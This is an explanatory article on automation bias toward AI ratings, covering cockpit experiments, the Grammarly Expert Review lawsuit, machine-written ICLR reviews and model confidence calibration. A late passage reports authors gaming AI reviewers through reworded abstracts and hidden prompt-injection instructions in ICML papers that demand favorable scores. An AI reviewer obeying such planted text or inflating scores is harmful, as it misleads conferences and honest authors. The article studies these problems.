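# Automation bias toward AI ratings that look like expert judgment

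## Automation bias and what an expert's rating implies

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence for it warrants, so that people carry the system's errors into their own decisions. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It has since become a concern in schools, clinics and public offices, where artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce marks, risk scores and review ratings in the same form as human experts. A person often has to check such a rating before it takes effect.

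Suppose a marking system gives a pupil's history essay 5 out of 10, and a teacher must approve or change the mark. The scanner dropped the second page, so the system marked only half the essay, but the complete paper copy is on the teacher's desk. If she approves the 5, she makes a commission error, which means following a system's wrong output. Suppose also that the system normally flags copied passages but missed one on the first page. If she overlooks the passage because the system did not flag it, she makes an omission error.

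### Origins in the cockpit

The idea took shape in the 1990s, as computers took over flight tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass" cockpits, where screens replace most of the dials. They defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). On this account, pilots follow the computer because its message is usually right and acting on it takes less effort than checking the other instruments. They need not think especially highly of the computer to do so.

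A 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others shows how large the effect can be. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that 75% of the pilots complied, while only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether people would miss such things even without an aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Some had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond; the others had only the instruments. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong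 instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always right. Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 without it. Using the aid was therefore reasonable, but students relied on it even when better evidence was on the same screen.

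The simulator's gauges showed the correct answer, but essay grading has no equivalent. A teacher who would have given an essay a 6 has not obviously made a mistake if she accepts the system's 5. Calling her approval biased requires a standard independent of the system's mark, which could be the missing page, a marking scheme, or the marks teachers give without seeing the system's.

### Not looking, and looking without changing course

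Automation complacency is a related term for when people detect fewer of a system's malfunctions than they would if they did the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link it to heavy workload, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency concerns monitoring, while automation bias concerns the decision a person makes. The two often overlap in practice, and researchers disagree on whether to separate them. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the words interchangeably. It seems better to keep them apart here, because complacency does not always lead to a bad decision. A teacher with ninety essays to mark may stop opening the paper copies, which is complacency, but this does no harm on essays where the system's mark is sound.

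Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is available, as when the teacher never picks up the paper copy. In the strong form, she reads both pages, thinks the essay deserves an 8, and still approves the 5. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had already made much the same distinction in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Their experiments suggested a further possibility, which they compare to "looking-but-not-seeing", in which the teacher would look at the second page without taking it in.

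Most of the early evidence points to the weak form. Manzey and colleagues review experiments in which an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted it, and few of them had first checked all the information needed to verify it. Skitka tried to isolate the question with written scenarios in which a flight computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. Seventy students were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average over 18 choices was 0.01. Some individuals favored the computer and others the gauges, but there was no general bias when participants were shown both sources. That suggests people in the simulator failed to check the gauges, rather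 than reading them and then discounting them.

However, the scenarios made the choice easier by stating each source's reliability as a percentage, and teachers have no such figure for their own judgment. The strong form of the bias does appear when people must weigh a machine's answer against an opinion they have formed themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved 29 of those estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

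The doctors' behaviour could be seen as reasonable because they were unsure of themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is well placed depends on the system's actual performance, not on the person's confidence. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then yields to a high-risk score even though he knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's. Their answer is convincing for the loan officer because he had a specific reason to doubt the score. It is less convincing for the pathologists, since an expert who switches to a source that is usually better will sometimes get a worse result, and one such result does not show that the switch was unwarranted.

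A trust game by Klingbeil and others, also cited there, is harder to dismiss. Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of a control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those given advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The strong form therefore seems real, though probably less common than simply failing to look.

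Some failures to check the evidence fit neither form of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, because evidence that nobody has time to consult is effectively inaccessible. If the school allows ten seconds per essay, the resulting errors are due to the timetable.

### Aversion and appreciation

People also err in the opposite direction. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice over machine advice that is equally good or better. The phrase comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), in which participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants chose whether their own forecasts (in one study, another person's) or a statistical model's would determine a cash bonus. The model forecast better in all five studies, but participants who had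 seen it perform, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Similarly, a teacher who saw the system mark only half of an essay last week may reject an accurate rating of 5 today.

In that paper, participants who had seen no errors chose the model more often than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Other researchers have often cited it, wrongly, as proof of a general distrust of machines. Logg and colleagues' own experiments changed only the label on the advice. In one, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves, averaged 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed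 to other people. They named this preference algorithm appreciation. It faded among professional forecasters, who relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns people who have just watched a machine fail and the other concerns people who have not. One proposal, from a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants summarised by MIT Sloan, is that people consider how capable the AI is and how much the task calls for personal treatment. If that is right, the same teacher might accept a machine's marks on a spelling test without checking them but object to its mark for a personal essay. Neither reaction is evidence of whether the mark is right. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are both failures to match trust to performance, and the same person can show both at different times.

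### What a teacher's mark tells a reader

When a colleague gives an essay a 5, a reader may infer that the colleague examined the essay, has relevant training, can be asked about the mark, and will answer for it if it proves wrong. People rarely state these inferences, but they are a large part of why an expert's rating deserves weight. A machine's rating supports some of them better than others.

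An expert's rating implies that the expert examined the case, and this is partly true of an AI rating. Dietvorst and colleagues contrast an admissions officer who reviews each application with a formula that combines set pieces of information based on the records of past students. The formula cannot account for anything its inputs leave out. An AI system that takes in the full text of an essay is more like the officer, and its mark may well depend on what this pupil wrote. But a human marker who found that page one ended mid-sentence would look for page two. An AI system might report the missing text or might mark only what it had, and a reader can't tell which from a 5 alone.

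The analogy misleads most about training, though the machine may also have the advantage there. A teaching qualification is evidence that someone can do a wide range of work, including marking essays unlike any she has marked before. The equivalent for a system is a record of tests on similar essays by similar pupils. Such a record can be excellent. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. A good record, unlike the mark alone, justifies giving the mark weight without any of the other inferences. But it is little guide to unusual cases, such as the loan applicant with an irregular income.

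When asked about a rating, a colleague can point to the paragraph for which she took off two points, and may change her mind on hearing about the missing page. Many AI systems can also give reasons and revise a mark when asked, but those reasons are further output and may not describe what produced the number. They can also increase trust without justifying it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Dzindolet and others in which an explanation of why an aid might err increased people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Romeo and Conti likewise conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make their decisions more accurate.

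An AI rating carries none of the accountability that an expert's rating does. A school can hold a teacher responsible for a careless mark, but it can't do the same with software, so responsibility must fall on the people who built the software, bought it or approved its output. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, explains that officials who hold a legal power must consider the decision themselves, and that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches that duty. Yet people can feel that an automated aid relieves them of responsibility, and in Skitka's simulator, the students who felt this way made more errors of both kinds.

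The pupil's parents, who see a 5 with the teacher's name under it, will draw all four inferences. If the teacher clicked "approve" without reading, a qualified person answers for the mark and the parents can question her about it, but no person has examined the essay.

### Misattribution and over-deference

The parents and the teacher make different kinds of mistakes. Misattribution means mistaking a machine's judgment for a human's or for one's own. Over-deference here means knowing that a machine produced the rating and still deferring to it more than the evidence warrants. Deference itself, which means moving one's decision toward a suggested rating, may be rational when the source is better at the task than the reviewer.

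Each error can occur without the other. Suppose the screen shows the 5 with no source label, and the teacher assumes that a colleague marked the essay first. She reads both pages anyway and changes the mark to 8. She has misattributed the rating but has not deferred to it. Now suppose the words "AI-suggested mark" appear beside the 5 in large type. She understands the label and approves the mark without opening the paper copy. Skitka's students were in this second position. They knew that the instructions came from an automated aid and that it could be wrong, and on average they rated it as less reliable than it was. In a follow-up experiment, neither telling participants that they must verify each directive nor showing the word "Verify" on the display significantly reduced commission errors.

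Suppliers can cause misattribution. Logg and colleagues note that companies selling algorithmic advice often present it as human. The clothing service Stitch Fix, for example, combines algorithms with human stylists and puts a personal note from a stylist in each box. Reviewers can also mistakenly credit their own judgment. People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have been shown, which psychologists call anchoring, so a teacher who settles on 5 after seeing a 5 may sincerely believe that she reached that rating on her own.

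People can over-defer to a system without trusting it much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since it comes from an incentive rather than a misjudgment of the system, but the machine's errors still reach the person being assessed. A teacher who must justify in writing every mark they change, but none they approve, has a weaker form of the same incentive.

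Correcting one error may worsen the other. In the weight-guessing experiment, people adjusted their guesses more when the same advice was labeled as an algorithm's than when it was labeled as a person's. If teachers behaved the same way, telling them that the 5 came from a machine would correct the misattribution but make them more likely to leave the 5 unchanged.

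## How a system's rating comes to look like an expert's

A rating can lose its source without anyone meaning to hide it. As a 5 out of 10 passes from the marking system to a pupil's school report, several people and programs handle it, and each leaves out something that seemed unimportant. Parents then see the number and a signature on the report, but not where the number came from.

### From model output to signed record

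The marking system's language model gives each possible mark a probability. It might put 40% on a 5, 35% on a 6 and 25% on other marks. If the software passes on only the most likely mark, the teacher sees a 5 and can't tell that a 6 was almost as likely.

An author may not know which model rated her paper, and the rating can depend heavily on the model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), several AI models rated the same 150 research papers, each carrying a "No AI" statement. Anthropic's Haiku gave the papers an average of 3.95, a borderline reject. Google's Flash averaged 8.08 and a reviewer called Jev averaged 8.43, close to an accept. Haiku rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, and Jev 99%. Two reviews of a paper by the same model differed by less than a point on average, so random noise doesn't explain these gaps. An 8 from Haiku would therefore be remarkable and an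 8 from Jev would mean very little, but the author can't tell them apart without the model's name.

Next, the software puts the value on a professional scale, whose wording often describes what a person did. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, asks reviewers to grade their confidence from 1 to 5. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reproduces that scale in a set-up for generating synthetic reviews. A reviewer who chooses 5 declares that she knows the related work well and "checked the math/other details carefully". A model can output the same 5 without having carried out any such check, whatever else its grade may measure. Similarly, if a school's marking scheme defines a 5 as "sound knowledge, little analysis", the mark implies that somebody looked for analysis in the whole essay, even if the scanner dropped a page.

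A model and an expert can also use the same scale differently. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* set a model's evaluations beside those human experts wrote for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. The model found many of the same problems as the experts, but it gave higher ratings and narrower ranges of uncertainty. A reader who saw only the ratings would think the model and the experts disagreed about the research, but much of the difference came from how they turned similar criticisms into numbers.

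The system's mark is then stored in a database column headed "Teacher's mark", which accepts any number from 0 to 10 from any source. The heading is now false, though nobody has lied. If the designers never added a second column for the source, the record of where the mark came from is lost at this step.

The teacher then signs, which makes her answerable for the mark. The record is the same whether she read both pages and agreed with the 5, raised a 4 to a 5, or clicked "approve" with the paper copy still in its folder.

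Later readers of the mark also lack all of this information. Next year's teacher uses the 5 to choose a class for the pupil, and an administrator averages it into a term grade. If the school then discovers that the scanner had been dropping pages for a month, it can't find the affected marks, because nothing distinguishes them from the ones teachers gave themselves. This seems to be the most practical problem with losing the source, since someone would have to review marks one by one that the school could otherwise have easily corrected as a batch.

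### Borrowed names: Grammarly's Expert Review

The school loses track of the source through neglect, but a company can also attach a false source from the start. Grammarly is a writing assistant with a self-reported 40 million daily users. In August 2025 its owner, Superhuman, introduced a feature called Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. The feature gave comments rather than scores, but it encouraged users to draw the same inferences as they would from an expert's mark.

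*Class Action Complaint* (2026), by the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, describes what customers saw after uploading a draft. The first messages were "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". Then came "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography that mentioned she had been a Pulitzer Prize finalist. Comments such as "Lead with personal stake" and "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name beside particular passages, and a button let the customer insert an example of the suggested change. The other "experts" included the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

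Software generated the comments, and none of the people named had read anything. Angwin alleges that Superhuman used hundreds of people's names without asking or even telling them.

The feature did carry partial disclaimers. The phrase "Applying ideas from" doesn't claim that Angwin had seen the draft, and another line described the suggestion as "inspired" by her. A careful reader could have worked out the truth, but the stronger wording came first, and customers saw the word "inspired" only if they clicked on a comment. A customer in a hurry saw a name, a list of credentials and a note in the margin, which is how an editor's comments normally look.

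The borrowed name also made the wrong person look accountable. Angwin points out that a customer who took the advice and then got a bad grade could blame her, though she had no part in giving it. An unlabeled rating would only have left readers unsure whom to question.

Angwin learned of the feature from an article that the journalist Casey Newton published on March 9, 2026, and she sued two days later in federal court in New York. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. Her claims rest mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names. Under California's common law, she must show that Superhuman used her identity to its advantage without her consent and that this injured her. She doesn't have to show that any customer was fooled, so she could win without the court deciding whether the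 screens misled anyone. She does allege that Superhuman designed the tool to make customers believe the experts were involved, but "upon information and belief", a legal formula for something a plaintiff does not know first-hand. Laws on claimed credentials, by contrast, protect the person receiving the advice.

Superhuman withdrew the feature on the day of the lawsuit. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized and acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt that the tool misrepresented their voices. He also said that the company had announced the withdrawal before Angwin filed her claim, that the feature had been used very little, and that the legal claims were "without merit". John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell,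 said the company's position was that "inspired by" does not claim direct participation. He called this "garbage" and argued that Grammarly used scholars' names to make its feedback feel more credible.

Kaag has a stake in the question, since he made a chatbot about Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind. His chatbot is still a useful comparison because it draws, with his agreement, on 30 hours of commentary he recorded for it. A reader who sees his name there can correctly infer that he had the thought, but not that he was thinking about the reader's question.

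The company's defense works better for "Inspired by", which might be literally true of a comment that a model based on Angwin's published work, than for "Finding experts to review your piece". The second phrase was false on any ordinary reading, because no expert was going to review the piece. It is unknown how many customers believed it. The case appears to be at an early stage. As of June 2026, Law360's docket page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), named John G. Koeltl as the judge and listed nothing after the March filing.

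### Borrowed standing: AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Angwin did not know that software was using her name, but in academic peer review, some experts have submitted a machine's work as their own. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference. Authors don't learn who reviewed their papers, so a review has authority mainly because the conference chose a qualified person to write it. If that person pastes in a chatbot's answer, the answer gets the same authority.

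In the autumn of 2025, ICLR authors began to complain about reviews that looked machine-made. One reported receiving 40 AI-generated questions from a single reviewer. The conference publishes its reviews, so outsiders could investigate, and the researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would. Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, took up the offer. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that the company's detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated, about 21% of the total, which *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) puts at 75,800. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement, from light editing upward.

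Reviews with more AI text tended to be longer and have higher scores. Emi argues that if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions, AI-written and human-written reviews would have the same average score. Because the averages differ, he concludes that reviewers were leaving the judgment to AI as well as the writing.

That is plausible, but the averages alone don't establish it. Reviewers who liked a paper may have found less to say and used a chatbot to fill out their reviews, which would produce the same pattern even though the judgment was their own. Earlier evidence also suggests a small effect. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 that paired AI-assisted reviews with human ones, in which the assisted review had the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. Leniency also depends on the model, so a conference whose reviewers all used Haiku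 might have seen lower scores.

ICLR already required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever they posted. According to Emi's summary of the guidelines, reviewers could use a model to fix spelling and grammar, but having it write the entire review potentially broke the conference's code of ethics. One reason was confidentiality, and the other was that the reviewer would be presenting an outside opinion as their own.

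In November 2025 ICLR announced penalties, including rejection of the reviewer's own papers, for very poor reviews that contained false claims or invented references. It then ran two detectors on every review and, when both classed a review as entirely machine-written, emailed the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a group of papers. Area chairs were to treat the result as one aspect of a review's quality, and ICLR said it would remove reviewers whom they repeatedly flagged for low-quality work.

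Although the rule required reviewers to disclose AI use, ICLR largely enforced it by judging the quality of their reviews. The organizers considered detectors "far from perfect" and did not want to punish a reviewer who had sound opinions and used AI to write them up. But an area chair judging a review on its quality had little reason to object to a competent machine-written one, even if the reviewer had broken the rule by not disclosing it.

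*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on language models.

ICLR's area chairs soon had to rely even more on the written reviews. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the identities of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its value before the authors had replied, then assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how each paper would have fared from a discussion that others had already held.

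### How far to trust the 21%

The 21% figure is itself a machine's rating, and no one confirmed by other means that a chatbot wrote those 15,899 reviews. A person who says that "a fifth of ICLR reviews were written by AI" leaves out that the figure came from a detector, just as the school left out that the pupil's mark came from a marking system.

According to Emi, the detector wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 texts that are entirely human. At that rate, 75,800 entirely human reviews would produce about eight false alarms, so such errors can't explain a figure of nearly 16,000, even if the true rate is many times higher than the company's estimate. Pangram also ran the detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated.

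The detector's results are less certain for reviews that combine human and AI work. A reviewer might write rough notes, ask a chatbot to turn them into paragraphs, and post the result. The review would give the reviewer's opinion, but the chatbot would have written nearly every sentence. Reviews from 2022 can't show how often the detector calls such a text "fully AI-generated", because hardly anyone was writing reviews that way then.

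*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, 32% as human opinions refined with AI, and 44% as human. Sem-Detect's figures were 5%, 61% and 34%. Nobody can say which is closer without knowing who wrote the reviews.

Each detector estimated that more than half of the reviews involved AI, but the estimates differ on how many reviewers handed over the judgment itself, which is what matters for misattribution. Even the lower figure, applied to the whole conference, would mean nearly 4,000 reviews. It seems safe to conclude that thousands of ICLR reviews presented a machine's opinion as a reviewer's, but 21% is better read as one company's estimate than as a count.

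### When the machine's review is better

One could argue that none of this matters if the machine reviews papers as well as the expert does, and that argument has become much stronger in 2026. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with human reviews written under unusually good conditions. They used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews collected between 2019 and 2026 by rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give scholars detailed comments on their drafts before journal submission. In a follow-up survey, 88% of the 74 authors who responded rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

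The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review each manuscript in two ways. In one, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the other, it had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews in pairs. It was shown each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the web-enabled AI reviews won 132 of their 134 comparisons with human reviews, and the other two had no consistent winner.

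An AI judge might favor AI reviews for their prose alone. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs of reviews each. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a machine.

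The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how useful a review seemed but not whether its criticisms were correct. A separate check looked for errors in individual claims. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of the AI reviews' claims found an error (about 5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (about 16%).

Other comparisons are less one-sided. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, mentions a study of 119 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Results can differ because such studies use different models and prompts. King and Worthington's result is good evidence that a leading model,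 carefully used, can give a scholar better comments on a draft than a well-paid expert. They did not test whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or whether AI should decide what a journal publishes.

Those manuscripts also came from scholars seeking advice, who had little reason to write for an AI judge. Authors who want an acceptance do have a reason, and two studies from 2026 suggest that they could exploit such a judge with little effort. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which language models rewrote 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and AI reviewers scored them before and after. The test used four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, and for every reviewing model more scores rose than fell. The rewriting mostly changed style, adding hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust". Changes that went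 beyond style mostly added interpretations that the papers' experiments didn't support.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewording only a paper's abstract could raise the rating an AI reviewer gave it. The study tested 100 papers from several disciplines, and its strongest method succeeded about 38% of the time. That method raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Both are lighter models than the one King and Worthington used, and a stronger model might be less affected. Smooth prose may sway human reviewers too, but an author can run an AI reviewer repeatedly and keep the wording that scores best, which is harder to do with a human. Some authors have already tried cruder methods. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* notes that papers at ICML 2025 contained hidden instructions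 telling AI reviewers to give favorable scores.

These findings are compatible with the Harvard result, because a model can write excellent comments on an honest draft and still give an inflated score to a paper that someone has polished for it. The Harvard result also does not show that the ICLR reviews were good, since each ICLR reviewer chose their own model and prompt, and some may have spent only a minute on the task. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites 2026 research finding that the ratings in fully generated reviews cluster together and do not distinguish good papers from bad ones.

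### Why quality does not settle the source

If a machine-written review at ICLR were as good as an expert's, its source would matter little for some purposes. If the criticism is that a proof fails at the third step, the author can check that step. Readers can't check a score of 8 this way. How much it should count depends on who gave it, so a reader with a false impression of the source can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

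Passing off a model's rating as a reviewer's also reduces the number of independent opinions the reader has. Human reviewers often disagree, so it is informative when two of them independently give a paper an 8. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that when two NeurIPS committees scored the same papers in 2021, their average scores had a correlation of only about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Jev and Anthropic's Sonnet, when asked for a rating alone, gave a paper the same rating both times in about 95% of cases. If two reviewers paste in the output of such a model, the area chair sees two experts agreeing, although both ratings came from the same model. This is true however good the model is, and the area chair can't correct for it without knowing the source.

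A reader who knows the source of a review also knows which errors to look for. An area chair who learns that an AI wrote a glowing review might check whether the results support the abstract's claims. With an expert's review, she might worry instead about rivalry or haste.

By signing a review, a reviewer also tells the conference that they examined the paper and formed this opinion themselves. If they didn't, that statement is false even when the opinion is correct. The conference may have had reasons to want a person's opinion. Turner accepts that AI now does well at improving papers, but argues that deciding what a field should read still needs someone accountable. Two aims of ICML's *LLM Policy* are to keep human assessment a crucial part of reviewing and to respect authors who don't want their papers fed to a language model. Reviewers may disagree with these aims and think conferences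 should automate the whole process, but that decision belongs to the conference, and reviewers who hide their use of AI make it for everyone.

The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, adds that finding out whether an AI review is any good takes about as much work as reviewing the paper. A reviewer who skips that work can't honestly defend the AI review as good, because they don't know whether it is. Once they have done the work, they have an opinion of their own to report.

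The Grammarly case more clearly separates whether advice is good from who wrote it. In *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026), Angwin complains that the edits offered under her name made sentences "worse, more complex". Good edits might have helped her reputation, but she still would not have written them.

The quality of a review is easily confused with whether an LLM wrote it. ICML asked its area chairs to grade each review from 0 to 6, and its form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, reserves 0 for a review that is generic, dismissive or apparently "fully LLM-generated". A careless human review and an excellent LLM-written one can therefore receive the same grade, and anyone who later studies the grades won't know why a review received a 0.

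King and Worthington note that another AI conference, AAAI-26, added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The conference then surveyed participants. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria and that 53.9% judged them useful. However, 49.4% thought the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Respondents could compare the AI and human reviews because the AI ones were labeled.

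## What a confidence grade from a model measures

A reader may know that a machine produced a rating without knowing what its confidence figure means. Suppose the marking system shows the teacher "5 out of 10, 90% confident". The software could have arrived at the 90% in at least five ways, none of which guarantees that nine in ten such marks are right. The teacher may assume that they are, which would be a fair reason not to check the paper copy if it were true.

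### Where the 90% can come from

A model's confidence grade may be a classifier's output score. A classifier sorts cases into fixed categories, such as "copied" and "not copied", by computing a score for each category and rescaling the scores so that they add up to 1. Rescaling makes the scores look like probabilities but doesn't make them accurate. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, checked a decision model's scores on messages that each belonged to one of 77 categories. Answers with a score of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and answers with a score between 0.6 and 0.7 only 44% of the time. Islam then used 50 messages with known answers to fit a "temperature", a single number that makes all the scores more or less extreme, which cut the error by a third.

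It may instead be the probability that a language model gives its own words. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token. Each probability depends on the question *q* and on the tokens already written, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer made of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*:

$$P(abc \mid q) = P(a \mid q) \times P(b \mid q, a) \times P(c \mid q, a, b)$$

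A longer answer has more probabilities multiplied together, so its overall probability tends to be lower, and researchers often correct for length. The 40% that the marking system assigned to a 5 out of ten in the earlier example is a probability of this kind. It measures how likely the model is to write "5" at that point, not how likely 5 is to be the right mark.

Most users never see these probabilities. If the software just asks the model to state how sure it is, the model generates the reply "90%" in the same way as the rest of its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that such replies are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They also note that a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated confidence doesn't, or the reverse.

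The software could also measure consistency by marking the essay ten times and reporting that nine of the marks were a 5. A system that received only the first page might give a 5 every time, but that agreement would be no evidence about the missing page. Confidence that looks like self-knowledge can also reflect consistency. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how concentrated the models' answers were, whether or not those answers were right.

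Finally, a second language model may grade the work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. If the essay meets nine of the ten criteria, the software might display "90%". That number describes the essay's quality, but a teacher might misread it as the chance that the mark is right.

Judges of this kind can do about as well as people. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had human experts and a language model rate conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Two experts agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the model agreed with the experts to a similar degree. Agreement also depends on the grading scheme. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between model judges and human graders scored 0.72 to 0.76 out of 1 when each criterion was either met or not met, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when graders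 could also give partial credit. Almost every mark on a ten-point scale is partial credit, so essay marking probably resembles the partial-credit case.

A second model's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. *A Supervised Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Lifestyle Management* compared how three human experts and two model judges scored answers to questions from prostate cancer care. The models' agreement with each other was 0.69, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.33 to 0.43. Agreement alone can't show whether the models were more careful than the experts or shared the same scoring habits.

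### Calibration

However the system arrives at 90%, the teacher can ask how often marks with that label are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, as are about 60% of those given with 60% confidence.

Measuring calibration requires a confidence level and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. For essays, the verdict is harder to establish. A school might count a mark as right if it falls within one point of the average of two teachers' independent ratings, but a stricter rule would make the same system look worse.

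The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

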